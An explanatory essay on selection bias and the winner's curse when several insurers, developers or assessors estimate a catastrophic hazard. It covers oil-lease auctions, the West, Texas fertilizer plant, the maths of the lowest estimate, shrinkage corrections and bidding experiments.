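# Selection bias in risk estimates when competing developers or insurers price catastrophic hazards

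## Who estimates a catastrophic risk, and whose estimate counts

Insurers, companies and governments often have to act on an estimate of a danger that nobody can measure directly, such as the yearly chance that a chemical plant explodes. Usually several parties estimate the same danger, and one estimate matters more than the others. If it matters because it is the lowest, it will probably be too low, even when every party is honest and right on average. Selection bias is the error that results from choosing an estimate because it is low (or, in an auction of something valuable, because it is high).

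Suppose the owner of a plant that stores ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode, asks five insurers for quotes. The plant's expected loss, the average an insurer would pay out per year, is $1 million, with no loss in most years and a very large one in a rare year. None of the insurers knows this figure, and they estimate it at $600,000, $800,000, $1 million, $1.2 million and $1.4 million. Each then sets a premium by adding a loading to its estimate for expenses, profit and a margin for error. If all five add 20 percent, the quotes run from $720,000 to $1.68 million, and the owner takes the lowest. Although the five estimates average $1 million, the chosen policy is based on an estimate that is 40 percent too low, and its premium falls short of the expected loss even with the loading. An insurer that anticipates this can add a further loading to offset it.

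The average of many estimates is often very accurate. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets, corrected some slips and found that the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's dressed weight. Individual guesses were much less accurate. In Galton's table, one guess in twenty is at or below 1,074 pounds, about 10 percent too light. A contest that used only the lightest guess would have lost the accuracy of the average. A group of British actuaries made the same comparison for insurance in the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009) report. They described an insurance quote as a bid in a reverse auction, where the lowest price wins, so the estimate that matters is an extreme one.

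### The oil leases

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil business. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, which later became part of Atlantic Richfield (ARCO), won virtually everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that this success filled the offices with dread. The company had overbid, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. Management asked the researchers for a bidding method. In the first attempt, Bill Campbell cut the bids by about 30 percent, but the geologists separately lowered their estimated chances of finding oil and the geophysicists shrank the targets, and the company bought nothing at the next sale. Campbell and Bob Clapp then simulated the bidding over 20,000 trials, and Capen took over Campbell's work in 1965.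 In 1971 the three published "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", where the term "winner's curse" first appeared.

When oil companies bid for a tract, it holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but some companies' experts estimate too high and others too low. The highest bid wins, so the winner tends to be the company whose experts overestimated the most. In insurance, the lowest bid wins, so the winner tends to be the insurer that most underestimated the loss.

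*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) collects mixed evidence on how badly oil companies did in auctions for drilling leases. Their estimates varied widely. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen later followed 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value; 62 percent of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, and concluded that the companies would have made money even if real oil prices had never risen. But they also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less, in Texaco's case by a factor of nearly seven.

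Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In one, the winner loses money, and in the other, milder version, it makes less than it expected. The evidence for the milder version is better, and that version is enough for the study of risk estimates. The winner's estimate is wrong in both, and a wrong estimate of the chance of an explosion matters whether or not the insurer makes a profit.

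The winner's curse requires a common value, one that is the same for every competitor, such as the amount of oil under a tract or the expected loss on a policy. Private values differ between competitors, so a collector who pays the most for a painting because she likes it best has made no error. Insurance involves both kinds of value. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party points out that insurers differ in their overheads, cost of capital and skill in handling claims, so the cheapest quote may come from the insurer with the lowest costs. A low price therefore doesn't prove that the insurer's estimate of the loss was low.

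### Three routes by which a low estimate gets selected

Price is one route for selection. As with the fertilizer plant, a customer compares premiums and takes the lowest, and need not know or care what the insurers believe about the hazard.

The most favourable estimate can also prevail without a customer choosing it. Suppose that several AI developers each assess whether their next model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Their models are similar but their answers differ, and the developer that finds the least danger releases first. The others' caution then protects nobody from that model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their simple model, everyone means well and the most favourable estimate determines whether the act happens. Real developers also gain from releasing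 early, which gives them a motive to believe the reassuring answer, and outsiders have limited means of checking it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds it disturbing that society relies so heavily on the developers themselves to discover and understand these risks.

In the third route, the client picks the estimator. A company that needs a safety report consults four auditors and files the most lenient report, a practice known as assessor shopping. This can happen without bad intent. An engineering team may run a hazard through four computer models, have no strong reason to trust one over another, and keep the one whose answer lets the project go ahead. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the more general case of estimating the value of several options and choosing the one that looks best. On average, the chosen option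 turns out worse than its estimate. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the decision itself need not be bad; the error is believing the estimate. Assessor shopping doesn't improve the outcome in the way that choosing among projects can, because the plant is the same whichever auditor the company picks.

The routes also differ in who bears the loss from an underestimate. An insurer that underestimates a loss has to pay the claims, so it has a strong reason to learn about the winner's curse and raise its prices. A developer that releases something dangerous may pay for only part of the harm, while strangers bear the rest. The company with the lenient report profits from the error until there is an accident. The bias is therefore probably best controlled in insurance, at least where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from them.

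### Insurance and liability terms

The way a risk is insured affects whose estimate sets the price. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. An insurer that covers a refinery for $200 million might keep the first $20 million of any loss and pay a reinsurer to take the rest. In an insurance pool, several insurers cover a risk jointly on common terms, as they do for nuclear power stations in many countries. A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, such as a group of farmers who insure one another's barns and share any surplus. A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures, such as a subsidiary that an oil company sets up to cover its own rigs, so the party running the hazard also prices it.

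Liability law determines when somebody who causes harm must pay for it. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a developer that could be liable for letting a computer worm escape from a poorly sealed test system. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil's standard examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbour's blasting with dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger.

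Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else bears part of the loss. An owner whose policy pays for fire damage has less reason to replace a corroded cable. The insurer can respond by inspecting the plant and refusing to renew the policy if the cable is still there next year.

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause, so it leaves the part it can't pay out of its own expected loss. Suppose a firm has $50 million in assets and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss to the world is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $50,000 a year. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the threat of damages doesn't give AI companies a proper incentive to prevent harms larger than their capital. The shortfall could be enormous. Oxford Law Blogs (2025)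 cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no single AI firm could cover a sufficiently catastrophic event.

A smaller-scale example comes from West, Texas, where a fertilizer plant stored ammonium nitrate close to schools and a nursing home. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) traces the plant's insurance history. Triangle Insurance covered the plant from 2007 to 2009 and surveyed it every year. Its specialists found corroded and exposed wiring, repeated recommendations that the company had not carried out, and noted in 2009 that the plant had no structured safety programme. Triangle then declined to renew. U.S. Fire took over in January 2010 with the same $1 million liability limit. Its lawyer later told an investigator that a policy of that size did not call for much on-site inspection.

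The plant exploded in April 2013. The blast killed 15 people and injured more than 260, and the company went bankrupt (Business Insurance, 2016). Insurance-related losses totaled about $230 million.

The plant's history shows that an insurer with a detailed and unfavourable view of it could withdraw without stopping it from finding cover elsewhere. It does not show that the cheapest quote won, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives no premiums, and the second insurer may have charged more than the first. Neither liability insurer had to form a view about a loss of $230 million, because neither stood to pay more than the first $1 million of it. Even if both insurers had estimated the danger perfectly, the low limit and the company's limited resources would have kept most of it out of anyone's price.

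### Biased estimators and biased selection

Each estimator's error has two parts. Independent error is particular to one estimator, as when an engineer misreads a gauge or is pessimistic by temperament. Shared error is common to all the estimators, perhaps because they use the same data or textbook. Averaging many estimates shrinks the independent part but not the shared part.

An experiment that Thaler describes separates the error bidders share from the effect of selecting the highest bid. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions, and also asked the students to estimate each object's value. The mean estimate was $5.13, nearly $3 too low, which should have protected the students from overpaying. But the mean winning bid was $10.01, because the estimates varied so widely that the highest bidder usually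 still bid more than the object was worth.

In that auction, the shared error and the selection had opposite effects. For a hazardous plant, both can make the winning insurer's estimate too low. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Triangle's surveys covered wiring and missing guards but did not focus on the danger of ammonium nitrate catching fire and exploding. If other insurers used similar checklists, all their estimates would have been too low, and the cheapest insurer's would have been lower still. Whether they did is unknown; U.S. Fire had not given the investigators its inspection records by the time they reported.

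A biased estimator's errors tend in one direction across all the cases it judges. The students were biased estimators of coins. The five imaginary insurers at the start were unbiased as a group, but the owner introduced a bias by choosing among them, and the resulting figure was 40 percent too low. *On Competitive Bidding*, a paper from 1975, put the oil engineers' version of this selection bias into a formal model in which a company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still too high on the tracts it wins. The model supported the engineers' claim and extended it well beyond their setting.

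The two faults call for different evidence. An auditor who checked every quote from an unbiased insurer, including those that customers turned down, would find that the errors cancelled out, but checking only the policies it sold would show claims above the estimates. A good record across all quotes therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates for the policies sold, and higher claims than expected on those policies do not prove that the insurer was careless or dishonest.

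The two problems also need different remedies. Better data about explosions, or a rule against shading the figures, can correct an estimator that leans low. Honesty rules don't reduce the bias that comes from selecting among estimators who are already honest. Better data reduces it only by narrowing the scatter between their estimates, and the remaining bias depends on that scatter and the number of competitors. Removing the rest requires adjusting the chosen figure upwards or no longer using the lowest figure to set the price. In the fertilizer plant example, a premium based on the average of the five estimates would have started from $1 million, the correct figure.

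## The arithmetic of the lowest estimate

The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party gives an example in which the size of the selection bias can be worked out by hand. Three people bid for a picture that is worth £63 million to each of them, though none knows it. Each bids £62 million, £63 million or £64 million with equal probability, independently of the others, and the highest bid wins.

The winning bid is £62 million only if all three bid that amount, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 27. It is £64 million if at least one bids that amount, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or 19 in 27. In the other 7 cases in 27, it is £63 million. The winner therefore overpays about 70 percent of the time, and the winning bid averages £63.7 million, even though the average of all bids is £63 million.

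With five bidders, the chance of overpaying rises to 87 percent and the average winning bid to £63.9 million. A wider scatter of bids also increases overpayment: with three bidders again, but where each may bid any whole number of millions from 61 to 65, the winner overpays in 78 percent of cases, and the average overpayment rises from £0.7 million to £1.2 million.

The same calculation applies in reverse to insurance. Suppose three insurers independently estimate the expected loss on a policy at £62,000, £63,000 or £64,000 with equal probability, and the true figure is £63,000. The lowest estimate is too low in 19 cases out of 27 and averages about £62,300. The average error is only about 1 percent because the insurers' estimates differ so little.

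### The general formula

Real estimates don't come in three neat values. The usual model is a bell curve (a normal distribution) around the truth, whose width is the standard deviation, s. About two thirds of the estimates fall within s of the truth. If n estimators make independent errors of this kind, the lowest estimate is above a given figure only when all n are above it, so multiplying the n probabilities gives the whole distribution of the lowest estimate. Its average is

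expected lowest estimate = truth − k(n) × s

where k(n) is a number that depends only on how many estimates there are. For two estimates it is 1/√π, or 0.56. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's values up to n = 10.

| Number of estimates (n) | k(n) | Chance that the lowest is below the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% |
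| 5 | 1.16 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |

The bias grows more slowly as more competitors join. Going from one estimate to three adds 0.85 standard deviations to the bias, and going from five to ten adds less than half of that. Even with 30 estimates, the bias is only about 2 standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The bias is proportional to the scatter, however, so doubling s always doubles it.

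The estimates behind the five quotes for the fertilizer plant ranged from $600,000 to $1.4 million, with a standard deviation of about $316,000. The formula predicts that the lowest of five such estimates will fall short by 1.16 times that, or about $370,000. In the example it fell short by $400,000, only slightly more than predicted.

The working party derived the same formula for insurers and noted that neither the average size of the claims nor their volatility affects the bias. A percentage loading increases the bias because it multiplies the insurer's errors along with its estimate. An insurer that adds 20 percent to every estimate also makes the shortfall in its premium 20 percent larger.

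The exact values of k(n) depend on the bell curve. The working party's simulations gave a slightly smaller bias for a distribution with a longer upper tail. But the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the distribution's shape, since the lowest of several estimates can't be above their average.

### Errors that the estimators share

The formula so far leaves out shared error. Let r be the correlation between the estimators' errors, which is also the fraction of the error variance that they share. The bias then becomes

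k(n) × s × √(1 − r)

Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, proved this for studies that estimate thousands of genetic effects at once, and the working party's formula contains the same factor. The factor appears because a shared error moves all the estimates up or down together, so it can't change which is lowest. Only the independent errors can, and their standard deviation is s × √(1 − r).

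Smith and Winkler's illustration, reversed to apply to hazards, uses two estimators, each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If their errors are independent, the lower estimate is too low three times out of four, because it is too low whenever at least one estimator is. If they always err in the same direction, the lower estimate is too low only half the time and is right on average.

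Because of the square root, sharing error reduces the selection bias less than proportionally. When the estimators share half of their error variance, the bias falls by 29 percent. It halves when they share three quarters of their error variance.

An estimate can have little selection bias and still be badly wrong. Tan and colleagues note that correcting for selection is unnecessary when the correlation is close to one. Five insurers who rely on the same flawed model will then quote almost the same price, so the customer's choice among them will hardly matter, but all five may be wrong by a factor of ten. An outsider can estimate the selection bias from the scatter of the quotes, which comes from the insurers' independent errors, but can't estimate the shared error from the quotes alone.

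### Estimates that differ by factors of ten

Estimates of a rare disaster can differ by multiples. Even in the oil auctions, where geologists had seismic surveys, Thaler reports that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest, and could be 100 times. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the Atlantic Richfield team settled on a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each figure follows a bell curve, because they saw that shape in the bids and theory led them to expect it. For instance, an estimate of the yearly chance of an explosion might multiply the chances that a fire starts, that it reaches the store, and that the store then detonates. An error in any of the three multiplies the result, so the logarithms of the errors add up, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a bell curve.

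The formula also works on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the true chance that a plant explodes in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and five insurers estimate it independently with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About two thirds of estimates lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The lowest of the five is on average 1.16 powers of ten below the truth, or a factor of about 15, so a typical lowest estimate is about 1 in 15,000.

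If the explosion would cost $10 billion, the true expected loss is $10 million a year, and the winning insurer estimates it at about $690,000. A 20 percent loading brings the premium to little more than $800,000. With two insurers instead of five, the lowest estimate would typically be about a quarter of the true expected loss, and with ten it would be about 1/35 of it.

Correlation changes the picture as follows, still with five estimates and a total standard deviation of one factor of ten:

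| Correlation between errors (r) | Typical lowest estimate | One standard deviation of shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/15 of the truth | none |
| 0.5 | 1/7 of the truth | factor of 5, up or down |
| 0.75 | 1/4 of the truth | factor of 7, up or down |
| 0.9 | 1/2.3 of the truth | factor of 9, up or down |

A standard deviation of a factor of ten is a strong assumption, because it implies that the highest and lowest of five estimates typically differ by a factor of about 200, far more than was common among the oil bids. If the errors are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, the lowest estimate typically understates the truth by roughly the square root of the ratio between the highest and the lowest. A tenfold gap between insurers' estimates then suggests that the lowest is about a third of the true figure, and a hundredfold gap suggests a tenth. Bids are a poorer guide than estimates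 here, since a company may bid low in the hope that no one else will bid.

The example also assumes that the estimators are right on average on the logarithmic scale, where an estimate ten times too high balances one ten times too low. These errors don't balance in dollars, so calling insurers "unbiased" about a rare catastrophe means little unless the scale is specified. If the true expected loss is $10 million, the high estimate is $90 million too high and the low one is $9 million too low. Estimators with the same scatter who were right on average in dollars would typically estimate only 1/14 of the true expected loss, with a few enormous estimates pulling up the average. The lowest of five estimates would then typically be about 1/200 of the true expected loss.

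### When the hazards themselves differ

In the examples so far, every estimator judged the same plant. Often the choice is instead among different options, as when a chemical company compares five sites for a new storage facility and builds on the one with the lowest estimated hazard. Some sites are safer than others, so the lowest estimate partly reflects a lower hazard.

The lowest estimate is still too low on average, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows. Call the chosen site A and the truly safest site B; they may be the same. A's estimate is no higher than B's, because the company chose the lowest. A's true hazard is no lower than B's, because B is the safest. So A's error, its estimate minus its true hazard, can't be greater than B's. The estimates don't affect which site is B, so if the estimator is unbiased, B's error averages zero and A's averages zero or less. The proof doesn't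 require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

The size of the underestimate depends on how much the sites differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors of one standard deviation. The expected error for the chosen option is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are identical, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. In the third case, the best option is chosen 92 percent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the second and third cases because of a mistake in the simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint those figures, which greatly understate the bias that remains when the options differ.

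Tan and colleagues point out that if the options form two groups that are very far apart, the bias in each group depends only on the estimates within it. Adding five obviously dangerous sites to the company's list would not change the bias, because none of them has a realistic chance of getting the lowest estimate.

When the true hazards also follow a bell curve, an exact formula gives the share of the lowest estimate's apparent advantage that is real. If the true hazards have standard deviation t and the errors have standard deviation s, the estimates have variance t² + s², and the lowest of n lies on average k(n) × √(t² + s²) below the typical site. A share t²/(t² + s²) of this gap is real, and the rest, s²/(t² + s²), is illusory. Hu and Tang (2026) give the formula in this form in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, for language models that rewrite their own instructions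 and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. They identify the illusory part as Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse.

Suppose that sites typically have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion, and that the true hazards and the errors both have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The lowest of five estimates will typically be around 1 in 44,000. Since half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between sites, the chosen site's true hazard will typically be around 1 in 6,600. By choosing the lowest estimate, the company found a site nearly seven times safer than the typical one, but if it believed the estimate, it would understate the hazard by a factor of nearly seven.

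### Shrinking the estimate

The same formula provides the correction. Move each estimate towards the typical value, keeping only the real share of the difference:

corrected estimate = typical value + t²/(t² + s²) × (estimate − typical value)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example the share is one half, so the company moves its estimate of 1 in 44,000 halfway back to 1 in 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, which gives 1 in 6,600. An insurer calculating the expected loss needs a still higher figure, about 1 in 1,800, because the true risk remains uncertain, and a risk twice the estimate would add more dollars to the expected loss than a risk half the estimate would remove.

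The number of sites doesn't appear in the correction. Smith and Winkler explain this in terms of conditioning. An estimator is unbiased if, given the true hazard, its estimates average out to that hazard. A decision-maker instead has the estimate and wants to know the average true hazard given that estimate. Shrinkage gives her this average for every site, so choosing the lowest corrected figure introduces no new bias.

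Shrinkage can also change which site looks safer. Suppose a thorough study puts the risk at site A at 1 in 5,000, with errors of about a factor of two, and a quick review puts the risk at site B at 1 in 15,000, with errors of about a factor of ten. Shrinking both estimates towards 1 in 1,000 gives about 1 in 4,400 for A and about 1 in 3,900 for B, so A is now the safer choice.

Hu and Tang tested the correction on real selections. They scored each rewritten instruction on a small test and again on 600 other questions, which gave a much better measure of its true quality. With 16-question tests, the winners' real advantage over the other versions was between 1 and 51 percent of the measured one, depending on the setting. The measured advantages were too large by 5 points on average, and shrinkage cut that error to 0.6 points. The bell-curve version of the formula overstated the scores' reliability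 where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, and it could make the same error when applied to disasters. Shrinkage made the estimates more accurate, but over whole runs an acceptance rule based on it did no better than keeping whatever scored highest.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, argues that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. A company choosing a site may care mostly about how the sites rank, but an insurer or a regulator needs the risk estimate itself.

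Shrinkage depends on a typical value and the spread around it, which can be hard to establish. Analysts can estimate both from the data when there are many comparable cases. *SAGE* (2026), another study of instructions for AI models, estimated an average improvement of 1.02 percent and a standard deviation of 1.88 percent in the real improvements, with a typical measurement error of 3.05 percent. Those figures imply that only about 28 percent of a typical measured difference from the average is real. For a new kind of hazard there may be no comparable cases, and Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised the same objection, and one worried that the correction could hide old mistakes.

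Ben-Haim's own method ranks options by how large an error each estimate could contain, measured in units of that option's own uncertainty, before the option failed a fixed requirement. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, site A can tolerate an error of 2.3 units and site B only 1.2, so A is again the better choice. The method avoids guessing how dangerous sites usually are, but it still needs a realistic figure for the uncertainty of each estimate, and it doesn't produce a corrected hazard for an insurer to price.

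Shrinkage only partly corrects the lowest estimate when insurers compete over one plant. Suppose each of five insurers knows how much plants generally vary and moves its estimate halfway to the average, as in the site example. The lowest figure is then typically about a quarter of the true value, instead of a fifteenth. The company choosing a site saw all five estimates, each for a different place. An insurer sees only its own, and the other four contain information about the same plant. An insurer that wins learns that the others were all higher, so it has to allow for that as well.

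### Fresh estimates and systematic errors

Another correction is to re-estimate the chosen option with new evidence that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual results were still off by about 6 points. For the chemical company, this would mean commissioning a new study of the chosen site and discarding the old figure.

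The new study's errors must differ from those of the first. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which uses a predictive model to both choose and evaluate assignments, yielded estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. They also constructed cases where choosing with one model and evaluating with another, trained on separate data, still produced large false gains because both models had the same systematic errors.

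An error of this kind can be small on average and still do great damage after selection. A model that ignored the fact that ammonium nitrate can explode might be accurate for most industrial sites. But a company using it to find the safest site would tend to choose fertilizer warehouses, and rerunning the model on new data would confirm the choice.

### Selection by a limit, and the highest estimate

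Selection bias can arise with a single estimate. Suppose a regulator approves a plant whenever one estimate of its annual chance of exploding falls below 1 in 1,000, and the true chance is 1 in 100. If the errors again have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the plant passes 16 percent of the time. It passes only when the estimate is too low by more than a factor of ten. Hu and Tang's calculation for a harmful change that slips through a test gives the average error in such cases as 1.53 standard deviations, which is larger than the average error in the lowest of five estimates. The typical estimate on the approval papers would be about 1 in 3,400.

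Choosing the highest estimate produces the opposite bias, which is equally large if the errors are symmetric. A cautious regulator that adopts the highest of five independent estimates would typically put a 1 in 1,000 hazard at about 1 in 70. A developer could cite the lowest of the five and an opponent the highest, and their figures would differ by a factor of about 200. Similarly, an inspector who visits the plants with the worst risk scores will find them less dangerous, on average, than their scores suggested. Averaging the five estimates on the logarithmic scale removes both biases and leaves a standard error of a factor of 2.8, plus any error all five share.

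## How informed competitors correct for the bias

An insurer's quote matters only if it wins. If its rivals are equally well informed and set their prices in the same way, winning means that all their estimates were higher. The insurer can work this out before it bids, so in the fertilizer plant example it should estimate the expected loss using both its own inspection and the assumption that the four other insurers thought the plant more dangerous.

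Suppose the insurer starts with a flat prior, meaning that before the inspection it considers every possible expected loss equally plausible. Taken alone, its estimate is then its best guess. But the lowest of n estimates is on average k(n) × s too low, so an insurer that knew it had the lowest would revise its guess:

expected loss, given that one's own estimate is lowest = own estimate + k(n) × s

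If every insurer adds k(n) × s to its estimate, the one with the lowest estimate still wins, but its premium now equals the expected loss on average. This addition is the break-even loading, which doesn't include expenses or profit.

For the fertilizer plant, with five insurers and a standard deviation of $316,000, the break-even loading is about $370,000. Adding it to the estimates of $600,000 to $1.4 million gives quotes of $970,000, $1.17 million, $1.37 million, $1.57 million and $1.77 million. The owner takes the lowest, only $30,000 below the true expected loss of $1 million. The insurer with the correct estimate quotes $1.37 million and loses the business. Anyone who saw all five quotes might conclude that the insurers were overcharging, because the average quote is 37 percent above the expected loss.

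When estimates differ by multiples, the loading is a multiplier. If five insurers' estimates scatter by a factor of ten, each insurer would have to multiply its estimate by about 15.

To calculate the loading, an insurer has to know how widely the estimates scatter and how many rivals it has. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describe a case where oil companies may have underestimated the number of rivals. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that average profits in the early Gulf sales were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so the companies may have corrected properly for the number of bidders they expected and then faced more. An insurer that expected one rival at the fertilizer plant and faced nine would add about $180,000 when it needed to add about $490,000.

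### Rational bidders and the number of rivals

Thaler cites a result by Cox and Isaac that the winner's curse can't occur if all bidders are rational. A rational winner may still lose money on a particular tract or plant, but not on average. Paul Milgrom described the reasoning in terms of good and bad news. Bidders treat low bids from competitors as bad news because they suggest that the object is worth little. For insurers, the bad news is high quotes from rivals, which suggest that the risk is large.

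This result applies only to prices. The winning insurer's raw estimate is still $600,000, so a regulator who read its inspection file would still think the plant safer than it is. Kagel and Levin point out that many theorists call this gap between the naive and corrected estimates the "winner's curse", even when bidders allow for it fully and lose nothing.

Rational bidders also leave themselves a profit margin, because a bidder that only breaks even gains nothing by winning. In Kagel and Levin's experimental auctions, the highest bid wins, and each bidder sees a private figure that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance, say $12, of the object's value. On average, the highest of four such figures exceeds the value by 60 percent of that distance, and the highest of seven exceeds it by 75 percent. A rational bidder whose figure is $100 bids about $88 in either case. With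 four bidders, $7.20 of the $12 discount corrects for the bias and $4.80 is margin. With seven, the correction is $9 and the margin is $3.

More competitors therefore lower an insurer's bid by reducing its profit margin, but also raise it by increasing the correction for selection bias. Insurers that only want to break even have no margin to cut, so only the correction changes their bids. One that estimates the plant's expected loss at $1 million would quote about $1.18 million against a single rival and $1.49 million against nine. The lowest estimate falls on average by as much as the correction rises, so the winning premium still averages $1 million, and the owner gains nothing by collecting ten quotes instead of two.

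Bidders' caution can outweigh the effect of extra competition. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) cites work by Bulow and Klemperer showing that in some auctions the price falls as the number of bidders rises, because rational bidders allow for the winner's curse. The equivalent in insurance would be the lowest premium rising as more insurers compete.

### Bidding in the laboratory

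Real bidders correct for the bias much too little to break even. In Bazerman and Samuelson's coin-jar auctions, students also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the jar's value. According to Kagel and Levin, less certain students did bid lower, but only by 3 cents for each extra dollar in the width of their range. If the ranges had matched the actual scatter of the estimates, and the errors had followed a bell curve, students bidding against nine others would have had to lower their bids by about 47 cents per dollar to break even. The number of bidders, which varied from 4 to 26, had no significant effect on individual bids.

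Those students had no practice and no feedback between auctions, and a few greatly inflated bids strongly affected the average winning bid. Kagel and Levin addressed both problems in their design. They gave each bidder a cash balance, ran practice rounds, and after every auction showed everyone all the bids, all the private figures and the true value. Bidders whose balance fell below zero had to stop.

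Over the first nine auctions, inexperienced winners still lost $2.57 on average, where rational bidders would have made $1.90. Only 17 percent of the auctions produced a profit, and 40 percent of the participants went bankrupt. The losses came from widespread overbidding rather than from a few reckless people, since 59 percent of all bids, and 82 percent of the highest ones, were above the level at which a winner breaks even.

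Participants with some experience learned to make money in small groups, but not in larger ones. With three or four bidders, they made $4.32 per auction, a little over half of what rational bidders would have made. With six or seven, the same people bid more aggressively and lost $0.54 per auction, while rational bidders would have made $4.82.

One objection was that the participants couldn't lose more than their cash balance. Hansen and Lott argued that someone with little left to lose may rationally overbid. A judgment-proof company has the same incentive. Kagel and Levin calculated that nearly all their bidders had enough at stake to make overbidding unprofitable. Lind and Plott then ran auctions in which participants had agreed to work off any debt by photocopying and running errands, and got largely the same results.

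Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran auctions in which the lowest bid wins, as in insurance, and recruited managers from construction firms, who regularly compete for contracts this way. The managers did no better than students. The researchers argued, in an explanation Thaler quotes, that the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade but not the theory behind them, so the rules no longer applied in an unfamiliar auction.

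People learn slowly in some settings even with constant feedback. Thaler describes a problem in which a buyer makes an offer for a company worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its current owners, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer that covers it. Most people offer between $50 and $75. But the owners accept $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Its average value to them is then $30, so the buyer pays $60 for something worth $45 on average and loses $15. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason. When 69 business students played the game 20 times, seeing the result each time, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

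In Kagel and Levin's auctions, bidders who had taken part in at least two earlier sessions largely overcame the winner's curse. They made profits, though well below what rational bidding would have earned, and most still bid too aggressively. They had seen the item's true value after every round, feedback that an insurer of rare disasters doesn't get.

The type of uncertainty may also matter. Participants in *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) overbid substantially when an object's value was uncertain, but their bids were consistent with rational play in strategically equivalent auctions where the unknown was a probability. They estimated the object's value differently in the two settings, but bid similarly once they had an estimate. An insurer estimating the yearly chance of an explosion is in some ways closer to the second setting, so results from coin-jar auctions may overstate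 how badly it would do.

### Cursed equilibrium

In 2005, Eyster and Rabin proposed a model of this behaviour called cursed equilibrium. Bidders in the model correctly predict how others will bid, but neglect the link between those bids and what the others know. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a game. Alice and Bob each have a wallet holding between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only what is in their own. An auctioneer takes both wallets and sells them together to the higher bidder, who pays the other's bid. Alice has $30, so she adds $50, the average for Bob's wallet, and bids $80.

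If Bob reasons in the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30. He then has $15 on average, so the two wallets hold $45. But she pays his bid, which averages $65, and loses $20. If both had bid twice what was in their own wallet, Alice would have paid $30 on average and made $15.

The degree of neglect is a number between 0 and 1, written χ (chi). A bidder gives weight χ to the value that ignores what winning reveals, and weight 1 − χ to the correct one. For the insurers with flat priors, this reduces the loading to

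(1 − χ) × k(n) × s

A fully cursed insurer (χ = 1) adds nothing to its premium to correct for the bias. If all five insurers had a χ of one half, each would add about $185,000, and the winning premium at the fertilizer plant would be about $785,000.

Partial neglect would also explain why winners in the experiments often lost money even though, as Kagel and Levin report, bids were closer to the rational level than to the fully naive one. Rational bidding leaves only a thin margin, so a bidder can make most of the necessary correction and still lose on average.

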